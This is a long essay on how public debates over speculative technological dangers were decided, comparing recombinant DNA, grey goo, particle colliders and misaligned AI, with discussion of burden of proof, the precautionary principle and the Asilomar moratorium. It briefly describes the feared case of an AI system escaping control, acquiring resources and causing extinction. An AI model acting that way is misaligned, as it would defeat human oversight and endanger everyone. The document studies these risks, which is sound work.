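# How public debates about speculative technological dangers have been won and lost

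## Four disputes about unproven dangers

A speculative danger is a harm that someone argues, from theory or by analogy, a technology could cause, before anyone has observed it. Several modern technologies have prompted public arguments over such dangers. Biologists in the 1970s debated whether spliced genes could start an epidemic, and in 1999 newspapers asked whether a particle accelerator on Long Island could destroy the Earth. Some of these warnings led to halts, inquiries and rules, while others had very little effect. Decision-makers had no record of past accidents to consult, so they had to judge the arguments and the people making them.

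Four disputes recur in discussions of speculative technological dangers, over recombinant DNA, self-replicating nanomachines, particle colliders and artificial intelligence. They are famous, so they are not a fair sample of all warnings. But in each, the feared harm was very large, and someone asked for the work to be stopped or delayed.

### What makes a danger speculative

Most hazards that regulators deal with are known to be possible, and the open question is how often they will occur. Nobody doubts, for example, that reactors can melt down. *The Epistemology of Technological Risk*, by the philosopher Hansson (2005), illustrates the difference with an explorer entering a jungle. The explorer knows that tigers and poisonous snakes live there but can only guess at the odds of an attack. The jungle probably also holds dangerous species that no one has described, and the explorer doesn't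 know what to look out for. A speculative danger is somewhere between these two. It is like an animal that no one has seen in the jungle, but that someone has described and given reasons to expect there.

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law-review article on how societies manage technological hazards, attributes most of the successes of recent decades to cases where the technology was new but the mechanism of harm was familiar. A factory may run an untried process, for example, and still emit smoke whose effect on the lungs doctors know well. Control came more slowly, and with more conflict, where the mechanism was also new. In all four disputes, people had doubts about the mechanism of harm.

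When the biologists Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974) called for a pause, they acknowledged in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* that their concern rested on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk". Nobody had been hurt, and Sundaram (2023) points out in *Existential Risk and Science Governance* that nobody had yet performed the potentially dangerous experiments.

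Harms that no one has thought of lie further out. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that many potential harms from the most advanced AI systems are of this kind, and that analysts therefore cannot list the events whose probabilities they want to estimate. A speculative danger is at least specific enough for people to debate publicly, which they can hardly do with a harm that nobody has imagined.

The weakest kind of warning is a claim only that something could happen. Hansson (2005), in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, a paper on nanotechnology, calls this a mere possibility argument: A can lead to B, B should not happen, therefore we should not do A. Such arguments are sometimes good. If a visitor to an arms factory picks up a newly finished pistol and, for fun, points it at his own head, "it can be loaded" is reason enough to stop him, even with no evidence that it is. But anyone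 can make a mere possibility argument against almost anything, since almost any action might, through some chain of events, end in a war.

Hansson proposes two tests for such warnings. A warning fails the first if the same action could just as plausibly have an opposite effect that matters at least as much. It fails the second if the bad outcome is just as plausible without the action. The worry that nanotechnology will widen the gap between rich and poor fails the second test, because nearly any useful technology could do the same. If a warning passes both tests, there is at least some reason to think it is about the technology in question.

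### The four technologies

Recombinant DNA is DNA made by joining pieces from different organisms. Researchers use enzymes to cut and splice the pieces, then put the result into a bacterium or yeast cell, which copies it along with its own DNA (US National Human Genome Research Institute, *Recombinant DNA Technology*). The method now produces medical proteins such as insulin.

Grey goo is the imagined outcome in which self-replicating machines, built at the scale of molecules, consume the living world. Each machine would build copies of itself from the materials around it, and the copies would do the same. The engineer K. Eric Drexler both promoted and warned about such machines in 1986. Nobody had made one at the time of the dispute.

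A collider accelerates beams of particles to nearly the speed of light and collides them so that physicists can study what comes out. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) on Long Island did this with the nuclei of heavy atoms, and the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva reached higher energies. Some people feared that the collisions might produce, among other things, a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of strange matter that, under some assumptions, could convert ordinary matter into more strange matter.

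A misaligned AI system pursues goals other than the ones people meant it to have. This is a nuisance in a weak system. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* describes the fear that a system far more capable than people might cause human extinction while acquiring resources or keeping itself running.

| Dispute | Dates | Feared event | Who raised it | Who could stop the work | Decision |
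|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | 1973–1979 | Bacteria with added genes escape the laboratory and spread disease | Molecular biologists in the field | The biologists themselves; the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder | Voluntary moratorium from 1974; NIH guidelines in 1976, eased in 1979; no Act of Congress |
| Self-replicating nanomachines | 1986–2004 | Escaped machines multiply and consume living things | Drexler, then other technologists and public figures | Governments and other funders, though no such machine existed | A study for the British government in 2004; no halt, and no rules aimed at self-replication |
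| Particle colliders | 1999–2008 | A strangelet, a black hole or some other product of a collision destroys the Earth | Members of the public, after press reports; a few physicists | Laboratory directors, the governments that paid, possibly courts | Safety reviews by physicists; both colliders ran |
| Misaligned AI | 1951 to the present | A system more capable than people escapes control and causes extinction | Computer scientists from Alan Turing on, some of them at the companies building the systems | The companies; governments | No general moratorium, despite an open letter asking for one in 2023; an international summit that year; binding duties for developers of the most capable models in a European Union law of 2024 |

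A moratorium is an agreed temporary halt to a kind of work. Whether anyone can arrange one depends a good deal on who controls the work, which differs sharply between the disputes. Public agencies paid for most gene-splicing research and for the colliders, and a funder can attach conditions or withhold the money. *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds that these research communities were small and closely connected, which let their members examine the fears in detail and without much inflammatory language. The same article lists nanotechnology and AI among technologies that have a single name but no clear boundary. A rule that covers everything under such a name will tend to restrict harmless work and miss some dangerous work.

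The table also shows that the gene-splicing alarm came from insiders, meaning people who work in the field that would create the danger, while the collider alarm came largely from outsiders. Drexler is harder to place because he theorized about and advocated machines that no laboratory was yet building.

### Who has to prove what

In any such dispute, one side carries the burden of proof, meaning that it loses if neither side presents any evidence. The standard of proof is how strong that side's case must be to meet the burden. Either can change without the other. For example, a town may require a laboratory to prove that its experiments are safe, which sounds strict, but then accept a letter from one professor as proof.

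The laboratory replies with a safety argument, a reasoned case, usually from the people running a project, that the project will not cause a stated harm. Some safety arguments produce a risk bound, a figure that the probability of harm has been shown not to exceed. Readers easily mistake this bound for an estimate of the probability. Suppose that a ferry has made 10,000 crossings and never sunk. If the crossings are alike and independent, and the chance of sinking on each is *p*, then the chance of such a record is (1 − *p*)^10,000, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3 in 10,000. The record therefore supports a bound of about 3 in 10,000 at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence. The true probability might be one in a billion, but the ferry has not made enough crossings to show that.

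### Heeded, real and reasonable

A warning counts as heeded when people act on it, and there are three degrees of action. At the lowest, a government or another responsible institution officially studies the danger. At the second, those doing the work voluntarily restrain themselves, and at the highest, they are subject to binding rules.

The gene-splicing guidelines of 1976 bound only research that the NIH supported (Congressional Research Service, 1982). They were not law. According to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, they were backed by professional obligation and the fear of losing NIH money. Losing that money is a serious sanction for a scientist who lives on grants, so the guidelines count as a binding rule.

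At the bottom of the scale, it is debatable whether a study should count at all. *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner's review of supposed overreactions to health and environmental hazards, counts only regulation, such as bans, restrictions and labels, and excludes decisions to investigate further. That makes sense for a review looking for needless regulation. But an inquiry is often the only response to a speculative danger, and leaving inquiries out would put a warning that a panel of physicists spent months answering in the same category as one that nobody read. Still, an inquiry can be a formality, which is a good reason to keep study at the bottom of the scale. *Social Control of Technological Risks* acknowledges that the risk assessments in the gene-splicing and collider cases may have served more as ritual than as a sound basis for going ahead.

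Whether people heeded a warning is a separate question from whether it was true. A danger is real if it existed as described, whatever people could have known at the time. A concern is reasonable if the evidence available at the time justified it, even if the danger turned out not to exist. If the pistol in the arms factory proves to be empty, the danger was not real, but the person who shouted was still right to shout. Conversely, a man who refuses to cross a bridge because of a dream has no reasonable concern, even if the bridge falls down that afternoon. AI Impacts reports that Paul Berg, who led the call for the 1974 moratorium, said in 2007 that the scientists had overestimated the risks but had had no data to go on, and that caution was sensible. Berg was defending the concern as reasonable while conceding that the danger was smaller than feared.

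The absence of harm also doesn't prove that a danger was not real. Someone who survives one round of Russian roulette was still in danger. When the chance of disaster was small to begin with, a good outcome was likely whether or not the danger was real, so some cases have to stay open.

### The grid of outcomes

Putting the two questions together gives six possible outcomes. The examples below come from outside the four disputes.

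| | Danger real | Danger not real | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Heeded** | Justified precaution: chlorofluorocarbons and the ozone layer | Needless precaution: saccharin | Precaution of unknown value: making lethal flu viruses more transmissible |
| **Not heeded** | Missed warning: greenhouse gases, for several decades | Harmless dismissal: polywater | Gamble of unknown odds: radio messages to extraterrestrials |

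A case can move from one row to another. Chemists worked out in the 1970s that chlorofluorocarbons, then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere, and governments took the matter up quickly. Greenhouse gases, according to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, reached the policy agenda only two to three decades after scientists had confirmed that their effect could be large. That case belonged in the lower row until then and afterward moved up.

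Regulators suspected saccharin, an artificial sweetener, of causing cancer. Hansen and Tickner reviewed 88 cases that other writers had put forward as needless regulation and accepted only four, including saccharin. The others were food irradiation, a blight of maize and the American swine flu scare of 1976, in which the official response itself caused some deaths. About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks and another third were unresolved. These figures do not give the rate of false alarms among speculative dangers, since the list consists mostly of chemicals and health scares that critics of regulation had picked out. Hansen and Tickner's test for "not real" is also of limited use here, because it requires only "high confidence" in the evidence of no harm, on a scale where high confidence begins at 67 per cent. A one-in-three doubt may be tolerable for a sweetener, but it would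 be absurd to accept that much doubt about the claim that a machine cannot destroy the Earth.

Polywater was a supposed new form of water. In 1969 *Nature* printed a letter warning that it might grow at the expense of ordinary water and end life on the planet. Other researchers soon showed that polywater did not exist. Acting on such a warning can permanently prevent people from learning whether the danger is real. Hansson argues that if scientists had heeded this one, nobody would have tried to repeat the experiments, and the world might still not know that there is no such substance.

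As for the other undecided cases, experts disagreed about whether the influenza experiments could cause a catastrophe, and the United States suspended funding for them while it assessed the risk. Critics of sending messages into space had less success. According to AI Impacts, a committee of astronomers drafted principles in 2007 under which an international body would decide whether to transmit, but the principles were never adopted and transmissions continued.

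A side can win the argument and be wrong. In an invented case, a town plans to spread a new film over its reservoir to reduce evaporation. An engineer warns that the film may react with algae and produce a poison, something nobody has ever seen happen. The manufacturer's chemist calls the idea fanciful. If the council sides with the engineer and orders a year of tests, the tests may find no reaction. If it sides with the chemist, the water may turn poisonous. Either way, the Council would have heard the same arguments, which can't establish how the algae will behave.

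Suppose the evidence on the day of the vote supports a 1 in 20 chance of poison. Poisoning would cost the town 200 million dollars, while a year of tests would cost 2 million and reliably catch the problem. Going ahead at once carries an expected loss of 10 million, five times the price of waiting, so the council should wait. Yet the tests will find nothing in nineteen cases out of twenty. If the council tested twenty such films, it would spend 40 million dollars and could expect to prevent one poisoning, and about nineteen of the engineers it listened to would turn out to be wrong.

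## The burden of proof

The town council only had to decide whether to pay for a year of tests. Most real disputes involve three decisions: whether an institution should study the danger, whether the work should stop, and, if it does stop, whether it should start again. Somebody has to make a case for each, and the case for stopping usually has to be stronger than the case for studying. Debaters often confuse these decisions. A scientist who asks for an inquiry may hear that there is no proof of harm. That might be a fair answer to a demand for a ban, but people hold inquiries to look for proof.

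### Studying, halting and resuming

The more harm a measure would do if it proved unnecessary, the stronger the case for it must be. If the reservoir tests had proved needless, they would have wasted a little money and some experts' time, while a permanent ban would have deprived the town of all the water that the film might have saved. An engineer who can describe a plausible reaction with algae has done enough to justify the tests, but would need much more evidence to justify the ban.

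Halting sometimes means giving up very little. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening drawbridge, which would save five minutes at a 1 per cent risk of killing everyone in the car. A sane passenger refuses without asking for more evidence, because refusing loses only five minutes. If someone in the back seat were having a heart attack, the same risk might be worth accepting.

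American courts can order a halt to activities that endanger lives. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson, 2017) cites a 1946 appeal over coal mining that threatened to undermine a railroad. The judges declared that a court "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". But everyone in that case knew that the ground above a mine can sink. When the parties dispute whether the harm is possible at all, a judge has to decide that question first.

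A halt usually shifts the burden of proof from critics, who had to show why the work should stop, to researchers, who then have to show why it should go on. How hard that is depends on the terms of the halt. Biologists let most gene splicing resume in 1975 under strict guidelines, without proof that it was harmless. AI Impacts quotes Berg's later remark that "nobody could say zero risk". The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, has proposed stricter terms for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It wants a moratorium until there is broad scientific consensus and public support for going ahead. The institute's president, the physicist Max Tegmark, defended this demand in *Superintelligence*, a debate on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. His opponent, the policy analyst Dean Ball, stressed the value of experimentation and the practical obstacles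 to such a policy. Consensus is a demanding condition because a determined minority of scientists can withhold it indefinitely.

A halt can also keep researchers from getting the evidence they need to end it. One early argument for the safety of the Large Hadron Collider was that any black holes it made would quickly evaporate through Hawking radiation. No experiment had confirmed this process, and Johnson notes that the collider itself might do so. A judge who required that confirmation before letting the collider run would have blocked an experiment that might have provided it.

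Johnson adds that the scientists behind an experiment often have a near monopoly on the relevant knowledge, which lets them choose how to put the question. Asking whether anyone has shown that the machine is dangerous places the burden on the critics, while asking whether anyone has shown that it is safe places it on the laboratory, though the answer to both may be no when nobody knows much.

### Price's argument for a low bar

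In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Price (2023) argues that the larger the possible harm, the less likely it needs to be before people should take a warning seriously.

1. People who receive a warning can make two mistakes. They can act on a false alarm or ignore a true one.
2. A sensible procedure takes account of what each mistake would cost.
3. When the possible harm is enormous, ignoring a true alarm costs far more than heeding a false one.
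4. So as the possible harm grows, people should take a warning seriously at a lower probability, and should need a stronger case before they set it aside.
5. Leading scientists warn that AI could cause human extinction, and the probabilities they give are not tiny. It is therefore reckless to dismiss them.

Price supports the second step with the philosopher Heather Douglas's comparison of emergency rooms and criminal courts, which place the burden of proof on different sides because the most damaging mistake is different in each. An emergency room treats many people whose chest pains turn out to be harmless, because sending home one patient with a heart attack could be fatal. A criminal court acquits some guilty people to avoid the worse mistake of convicting an innocent one.

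The fourth step follows from the same cost comparison as the reservoir story. If an inquiry costs *c* and would prevent a loss *L*, it pays for itself when the probability that the danger is real exceeds *c*/*L*. For a $1 million inquiry that would prevent a $100 million loss, that threshold is 1 in 100. If the loss is $1 trillion, the threshold is 1 in a million.

Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers at the company that supplied the seals on its booster rockets had warned that the seals might fail in the cold, and the day before the launch they recommended a delay. A NASA manager asked whether they wanted him to wait until April, and the company's managers then overruled the engineers. NASA's management had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of disaster, but the engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman later surveyed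 put the actual risk at about 1 in 100. For AI, Price suggests a risk limit based on airlines, which have roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights, and calls even this a very crude upper bound.

The *Challenger* engineers wanted only a short halt, and a few days' delay mattered little compared with seven lives. A long or general halt is harder to justify in this way because the third step may fail. Suppose a technology has 1 chance in 1,000 of causing a disaster and 1 chance in 10 of preventing another disaster of the same size. Banning it would then be a hundred times as dangerous as allowing it. Price was answering a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that dismissed the warnings about AI, and he wanted people to take them seriously but didn't ask for a ban.

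### Extraordinary claims

The astronomer Carl Sagan popularized a rival rule, that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Under this rule, someone who says an experiment might end the world needs far better evidence than someone who says it might cause minor damage.

The rule follows from how evidence changes probabilities. The odds on a claim after seeing some evidence are the earlier odds multiplied by how many times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. If a danger has a 1 in a million chance of being real, and a physicist publishes a calculation that is 100 times likelier to appear if the danger is real than if it is not, the chance rises to only about 1 in 10,000, so it would be a mistake to believe in the danger.

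But a probability of 1 in 10,000 is still a hundred times the 1 in a million at which a $1 million inquiry into a trillion-dollar loss pays for itself. Sagan's rule concerns what to believe and Price's concerns what to do, so the two don't really conflict. For example, a council can order tests for a poison that it thinks probably doesn't exist.

Price's rule works best for deciding whether to study a danger, because a false alarm then does little damage. Sagan's is more useful when critics want to halt valuable work. People who would give up large benefits can reasonably ask for evidence that substantially raises the estimated probability of the danger, although they need less of it as the possible harm grows.

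Sagan's rule can count against researchers who want to resume work or dismiss a danger altogether. The claim that an untried machine has less than one chance in a billion of destroying the Earth is extraordinary, because people are seldom entitled to that much confidence about anything new. Johnson points out that when experts calculate a very small risk, the chance that they made a mistake is many times larger than the risk they calculated. Price agrees with Sagan's rule on this point, since he sets an exceedingly high bar for dismissing a possible catastrophe.

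### The precautionary principle

Many laws and treaties apply the precautionary principle to uncertain dangers. *The Paralyzing Principle*, by the legal scholar Sunstein (2002), divides the principle into weak and strong forms. Under the weak form in the 1992 Rio Declaration, "lack of full scientific certainty" is not a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. This lowers the standard of proof for regulation below certainty but leaves nearly everything else open. Sunstein thinks no reasonable person could object to the weak form.

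Under the strong form of the precautionary principle, regulators must act whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and action is expensive. The risk needs only minimal scientific plausibility. Under the United Nations World Charter for Nature of 1982, if "potential adverse effects are not fully understood, the activities should not proceed". Environmentalists who met at Wingspread, in Wisconsin, in 1998 declared that the proponent of an activity, "rather than the public, should bear the burden of proof".

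Sunstein objects that the strong form of the precautionary principle rules out every option, including doing nothing. A government that keeps new medicines off the market until long trials are over protects people from bad drugs, but lets others die waiting for good ones. If it bans nuclear power, the country will probably burn more coal. Even the cost of a rule may do harm, because poorer people tend to be less healthy. Sunstein's example is a stricter American limit on arsenic in drinking water, which would have cost more than $200 million a year and might have saved as few as six lives annually. By the lowest estimate Sunstein reports, every $7 million of regulatory spending leads to one death through lost income. At that rate, the limit would cause nearly 30 deaths a year. Sunstein doesn't endorse the estimate, but a regulator following the strong form couldn't ignore it, because the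 strong form requires avoiding every possible risk.

*Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) suggests that people find the strong form of the principle workable only because they overlook some of the risks. For example, they mind losses more than they value equal gains, so the harm a new product might do stands out more than the harm it might prevent. Many people also assume that nature is benign and that danger comes mainly from human interference.

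*Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (Sachs 2011) defends the strong form as a rule about who must supply the evidence on safety. If firms carry that burden, they have a reason to investigate the hazards of what they sell. This is a good answer as long as firms can meet the standard of proof. Drug companies must show that their medicines are safe enough before they sell them, and they regularly succeed, although patients wait longer for new drugs as a result. If the standard were certainty, no company would succeed, and Sunstein's objection would apply in full.

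The objection also matters more in some disputes than in others. Postponing a particle collider costs money and delays discoveries, but it probably wouldn't kill anyone. A long halt to gene splicing would have delayed the medicines that came out of it. People who call for a long halt to AI also have to account for the benefits that would arrive late.

### Tiny probabilities of vast harm

In Price's argument, the bar falls as the harm grows, and it can fall almost to zero. Philosophers call the resulting problem Pascal's mugging. In one version, an unarmed stranger threatens to kill a trillion people by magic unless his victim hands over a wallet. The stranger is almost certainly lying, but multiplying a tiny probability by a trillion deaths makes handing over the wallet look prudent. If the victim still doubts him, the stranger can raise the number. Someone who reasoned this way about technology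 could forbid almost anything by describing a large enough disaster.

Price accepts that this is a reasonable point but replies that, in practice, people have to rely on the expertise of those raising the concern, which the mugger lacks. Price adds that the probabilities people claim for AI are far from tiny. AI Impacts cites two self-described optimists who put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at roughly 1 per cent, and a survey in which the median AI researcher gave 5 to 10 per cent for outcomes such as extinction. These figures are opinions, but they are high enough to be worrying without assuming astronomical stakes.

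The second reply doesn't help with colliders, where most of the probabilities under discussion were tiny. Hansson's tests for mere possibilities work better. The mugger's threat fails the first test, because a stranger with magic powers might just as plausibly kill a trillion people if he gets the wallet. A warning is more likely to pass if it includes a specific mechanism and an explanation of why the experiment would trigger it.

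In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the physicist Kent (2003) faced a similar complaint after proposing far stricter limits on collider risk than the machines' defenders had accepted. Critics said that taking such limits seriously would stop many other activities. Kent replied that nobody had shown which ones, and that research can often greatly lower the upper bound on a risk before an experiment begins. If a strict policy proved impossible to apply consistently, people would have to reconsider it.

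However, the costs of even cheap precautions add up. In *Averting Catastrophes*, the economists Martin and Pindyck (2014) argue that simple cost-benefit analysis breaks down when a society faces several possible catastrophes, because precautions that are each worth buying alone may not all be worth buying together. A household might sensibly spend a tenth of its income to remove any one of twelve dangers, but removing all twelve would cost more than it earns.

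### Posner's calculation for the Brookhaven collider

When there are risks on both sides, one way to decide is to add up the risks on each side and compare them. American judges sometimes use a rule from a 1947 case in which Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether a company should have kept an attendant on a moored barge. The rule compares the cost of a precaution with the expected loss without it. In *Catastrophe* (2004), the judge Richard Posner used the same kind of analysis to ask whether the collider at Brookhaven, on Long Island, was worth running. The book also covers asteroids, climate change and bioterrorism. *The Big One* (Parson 2007) reviews it critically.

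Johnson's earlier article, *The Black Hole Case* (2009), sets out Posner's figures and then repeats the calculation with slightly different ones. Both versions discount later years, counting future money as worth less than present money.

| | Posner | Johnson's rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit of the research per year | $250 million | $350 million |
| Benefit over ten years, discounted | $2.1 billion | $3.0 billion |
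| Cost of building and running the collider | $1.7 billion | $1.7 billion |
| Value of one human life | $50,000 | $35,000 |
| Loss if everyone dies, discounted | $500 trillion | $180 trillion |
| Chance of this over ten years | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| Expected loss | $500 million | $180 million |
| Net result | minus $100 million | plus $1.1 billion |

Posner calculated that the collider was not worth running, while Johnson calculated that it was an excellent investment. Posner admitted to having plucked the annual benefit "out of the air", and Johnson did the same. The value of a life was hardly better supported. Studies of the extra wages that people demand for dangerous jobs put it at around $5 million. Posner reduced this to $50,000, reasoning that people ask for disproportionately little to accept a very small risk. He then multiplied it by six billion people and doubled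 the total as a crude allowance for future generations.

Johnson seems to have left out the doubling. Including it would make the loss in the rerun about $350 trillion and the net gain about $950 million, so the answer would hardly change. Either of Johnson's changes alone is enough to make Posner's result positive, and so is a slightly smaller probability of disaster. Posner put the collider's net benefit at $400 million before counting the risk. The expected loss cancels out that benefit when the chance of disaster is 1 in 1.25 million, and Posner had assumed 1 in a million. Nobody can measure the probability of an unknown kind of catastrophe precisely enough to tell those two figures apart.

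In Posner's partial defense, he was trying to show that the collider looked like a bad bargain even on generous assumptions, and he described $250 million a year as a gross exaggeration of the benefits. Both of Johnson's changes favor the laboratory even more. Changes in the other direction have much larger effects. Johnson calculates that if a life is worth the usual $5 million, the loss is $30 quadrillion, and a one in a million chance of it is an expected loss of $30 billion, or 75 times the collider's net benefit. At the extreme, if someone treats the end of the world as an infinite loss, the expected loss is zero when the probability is exactly zero and infinite when it is any higher, even one in a trillion.

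The rerun therefore shows only that Posner's method could not determine whether the collider was worth its risk, because the uncertainty in the inputs was far larger than the difference between a gain and a loss. The decision then depends on who bears the burden of proof. Neither side could prove its case, so the collider would run if critics had to prove that it would do more harm than good, and stay off if the laboratory had to prove the opposite.

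### Whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere

Johnson compares the danger from a collider to that of eating a peach that has a one in a billion chance of carrying lethal bacteria. The peach either carries them or it doesn't, and the odds only reflect the eater's ignorance. Likewise, the laws of physics either allow a collider to destroy the Earth or they don't. Two leaders of the American atomic bomb project gave very different accounts of a danger of this kind.

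In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked a few colleagues at Berkeley whether the heat of an atomic bomb might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse and release energy, starting a reaction that would spread through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe, who later headed the Manhattan Project's theoretical division, recalled the episode in an interview published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* (Horgan, 2015). He said that J. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to direct the Los Alamos laboratory, took the idea to Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago. Meanwhile Bethe did a calculation and found the reaction "incredibly unlikely". Another physicist, Emil Konopinski, later did the work in more detail.

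For the air to burn, fusion would have to supply energy faster than the hot gas radiated it away. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes a 1946 report in which three of the project's scientists concluded that the losses would exceed the gains at any temperature. Where they lacked measurements, they assumed values that made a fire more likely. Kent points out that they still left open a remote chance that the air might burn in some more complicated way, and that they recommended further work.

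The public heard about the question in 1959, when a magazine published the novelist Pearl Buck's account of a conversation with Compton. According to Buck, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, but calculation put it slightly lower. After a radiation physicist repeated the figure in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Bethe wrote in 1976 that "ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible."

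Bethe was almost certainly right that no calculation had produced Compton's number. Kent found nothing in the 1946 report from which anyone could derive it, and Bethe told him through an intermediary in 2000 that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head". Bethe also believed that Buck had misunderstood Compton. But Compton lived for three years after Buck's article appeared and apparently never corrected it.

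Even if three in a million was worthless as an estimate of the risk, it could still have been the most risk Compton would accept. How much risk to accept is a value judgment, which physics can't refute. AI Impacts calculates that a three in a million chance of killing everyone alive in 1945 equals about 7,000 expected deaths. Compton set this limit while fearing that Germany might get the bomb first. He told Buck that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity. If Buck reported this correctly, Compton thought that even in wartime, a very small chance of this was enough to halt the work.

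Bethe may have been right that igniting the air was "impossible," and later calculations supported him, but before the first test people could know this only through calculations, which are sometimes wrong. In 1954, American weapon designers expected a hydrogen bomb to yield 6 megatons, and it yielded 15 (Nielsen, 2026, *Which Future?*). An error of that size in a bomb's energy does not mean that the atmosphere could ignite, but it is a reason to have someone else check the work. Although Bethe's own calculations had already convinced him that the danger did not exist, he called public concern about chain reactions in the atmosphere "very well taken" in a March 1946 magazine article and said that the question needed examining in great detail (Bethe, 1946).

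In The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025), Tegmark urged AI companies to do a calculation like Compton's before releasing superintelligent systems. He estimated a 90 per cent chance that such a system would threaten human existence. He calls the probability of losing control the Compton constant. PC Gamer quotes him as saying that it is not enough for the companies to say "we feel good about it". His demand would put the burden of proof on the developers, although Compton may never have done the calculation on which it is modelled.

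## Researchers who halted their own work: recombinant DNA

Some thirty years after physicists secretly discussed whether a bomb could ignite the air, molecular biologists began to worry about their own experiments. They published their concerns and stopped some of the work, although no government had told them to and the experiments had hurt nobody.

### One laboratory stops

In December 1970 Janet Mertz, a new graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, began preparing to put genes from a monkey virus called SV40 into *Escherichia coli*, a common laboratory bacterium. She planned to join the virus's DNA to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy as they grow, so that the bacteria would make many copies of the viral genes. SV40 can turn some animal cells cancerous, and Yi (2025) explains in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* that Mertz hoped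 to learn what its genes did and how tumors begin.

Mertz described the plan in June 1971 at a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, in New York. It alarmed her teacher there, Robert Pollack, because SV40 caused uncontrolled growth in hamster cells, nobody knew whether it could cause cancer in people, and *E. coli* lives in the human gut. Pollack telephoned Berg to object. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025) describes a tense conversation in which Berg dismissed the worry. But Berg then consulted friends and colleagues and suspended the work that winter. He could not say with certainty that he and his staff were safe, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

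Pollack had no evidence that the altered bacteria would harm anyone. Berg voluntarily accepted the burden of proving them safe and held himself to a standard close to certainty.

Mertz also told Berg that she would not go on, because she feared the work would bring the genetic engineering of people closer and thought society should decide whether it wanted such discoveries. In 1972 she and a colleague, Ronald Davis, found a much easier way to join DNA molecules, using an enzyme that left the cut ends sticky. When someone at a meeting that August asked whether she had put her new hybrids of virus and plasmid into bacteria, she answered that she had autoclaved them, destroying them with hot steam.

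Stanley Cohen at Stanford and Herbert Boyer at the University of California, San Francisco, applied the easier method to bacterial genes, and in March 1973 they got bacteria to copy the joined DNA. Yi argues that the halt in Berg's laboratory gave them the opportunity. Cohen and Boyer, rather than Mertz, became the legal inventors of the technique. If one researcher stops alone, someone else may do the work, so a worried researcher has good reason to ask everyone to stop together.

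Berg had meanwhile organized a meeting on the hazards of tumor viruses, held in January 1973 at Asilomar, a conference center on the California coast. He told the participants that failing to investigate the hazards seriously was "to play Russian roulette" with other people's health as well as their own. Francis Black of Yale countered that even five or ten deaths might be acceptable given the lives that cancer research would save. Afterward Berg had his staff tested for antibodies to SV40. All of them had antibodies, so the virus had been getting from the glassware into the people, though none of them reported any illness.

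### From gut bacteria to an epidemic

The accident that biologists feared would happen in steps:

1. Researchers put a harmful gene, such as a tumor gene from SV40, into *E. coli*, which copies the gene whenever it divides.
2. Some of the bacteria get into a laboratory worker. Biologists still sucked liquids into glass tubes by mouth, and blending a culture threw fine droplets into the air.
3. The bacteria survive in the worker's gut, or pass the gene to bacteria that already live there.
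4. Bacteria carrying the gene leave the worker's body and spread to other people, and perhaps to animals and plants.
5. The gene causes disease. The bacteria might make a harmful protein, or the viral DNA might enter human cells and start tumors.

A gene for a toxin or for antibiotic resistance could follow the same route. Tumor genes were especially worrying because cancers usually take years to appear, and by then the bacteria might have spread widely.

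The antibodies in Berg's staff made the second step plausible, but biologists knew much less about the later ones. In *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) admitted that they knew little about how well laboratory strains survive outside, and even less about whether the added DNA would help or hinder them. They knew nothing about whether bacteria carrying DNA from higher organisms could infect animals or people. Still, an epidemic required every step, so a reliable barrier at any one of them would prevent it.

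### Two letters and a moratorium

Boyer announced the March results in June 1973 at a Gordon Conference, one of a series of small scientific meetings. Most attendees voted to alert the National Academy of Sciences. Singer and Soll, who had chaired the meeting, drafted a letter asking the Academy's president for a committee to study the problem and, if necessary, recommend guidelines. They wrote that some of the new hybrid molecules "are potentially hazardous" (Singer and Soll, 1973).

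Berg thought this was too strong. On June 27, in *Letter from Paul Berg to Maxine Singer*, he complained that the draft made the work sound as if it might very well be dangerous, when "we have no way of knowing whether it is or not". He suggested adding that there was no sign of any hazard so far. The version that Yi quotes from print says only that the molecules "may prove hazardous". This small change mattered because calling the molecules hazardous would have required evidence, whereas admitting ignorance was enough to justify an inquiry, which was all the published letter requested.

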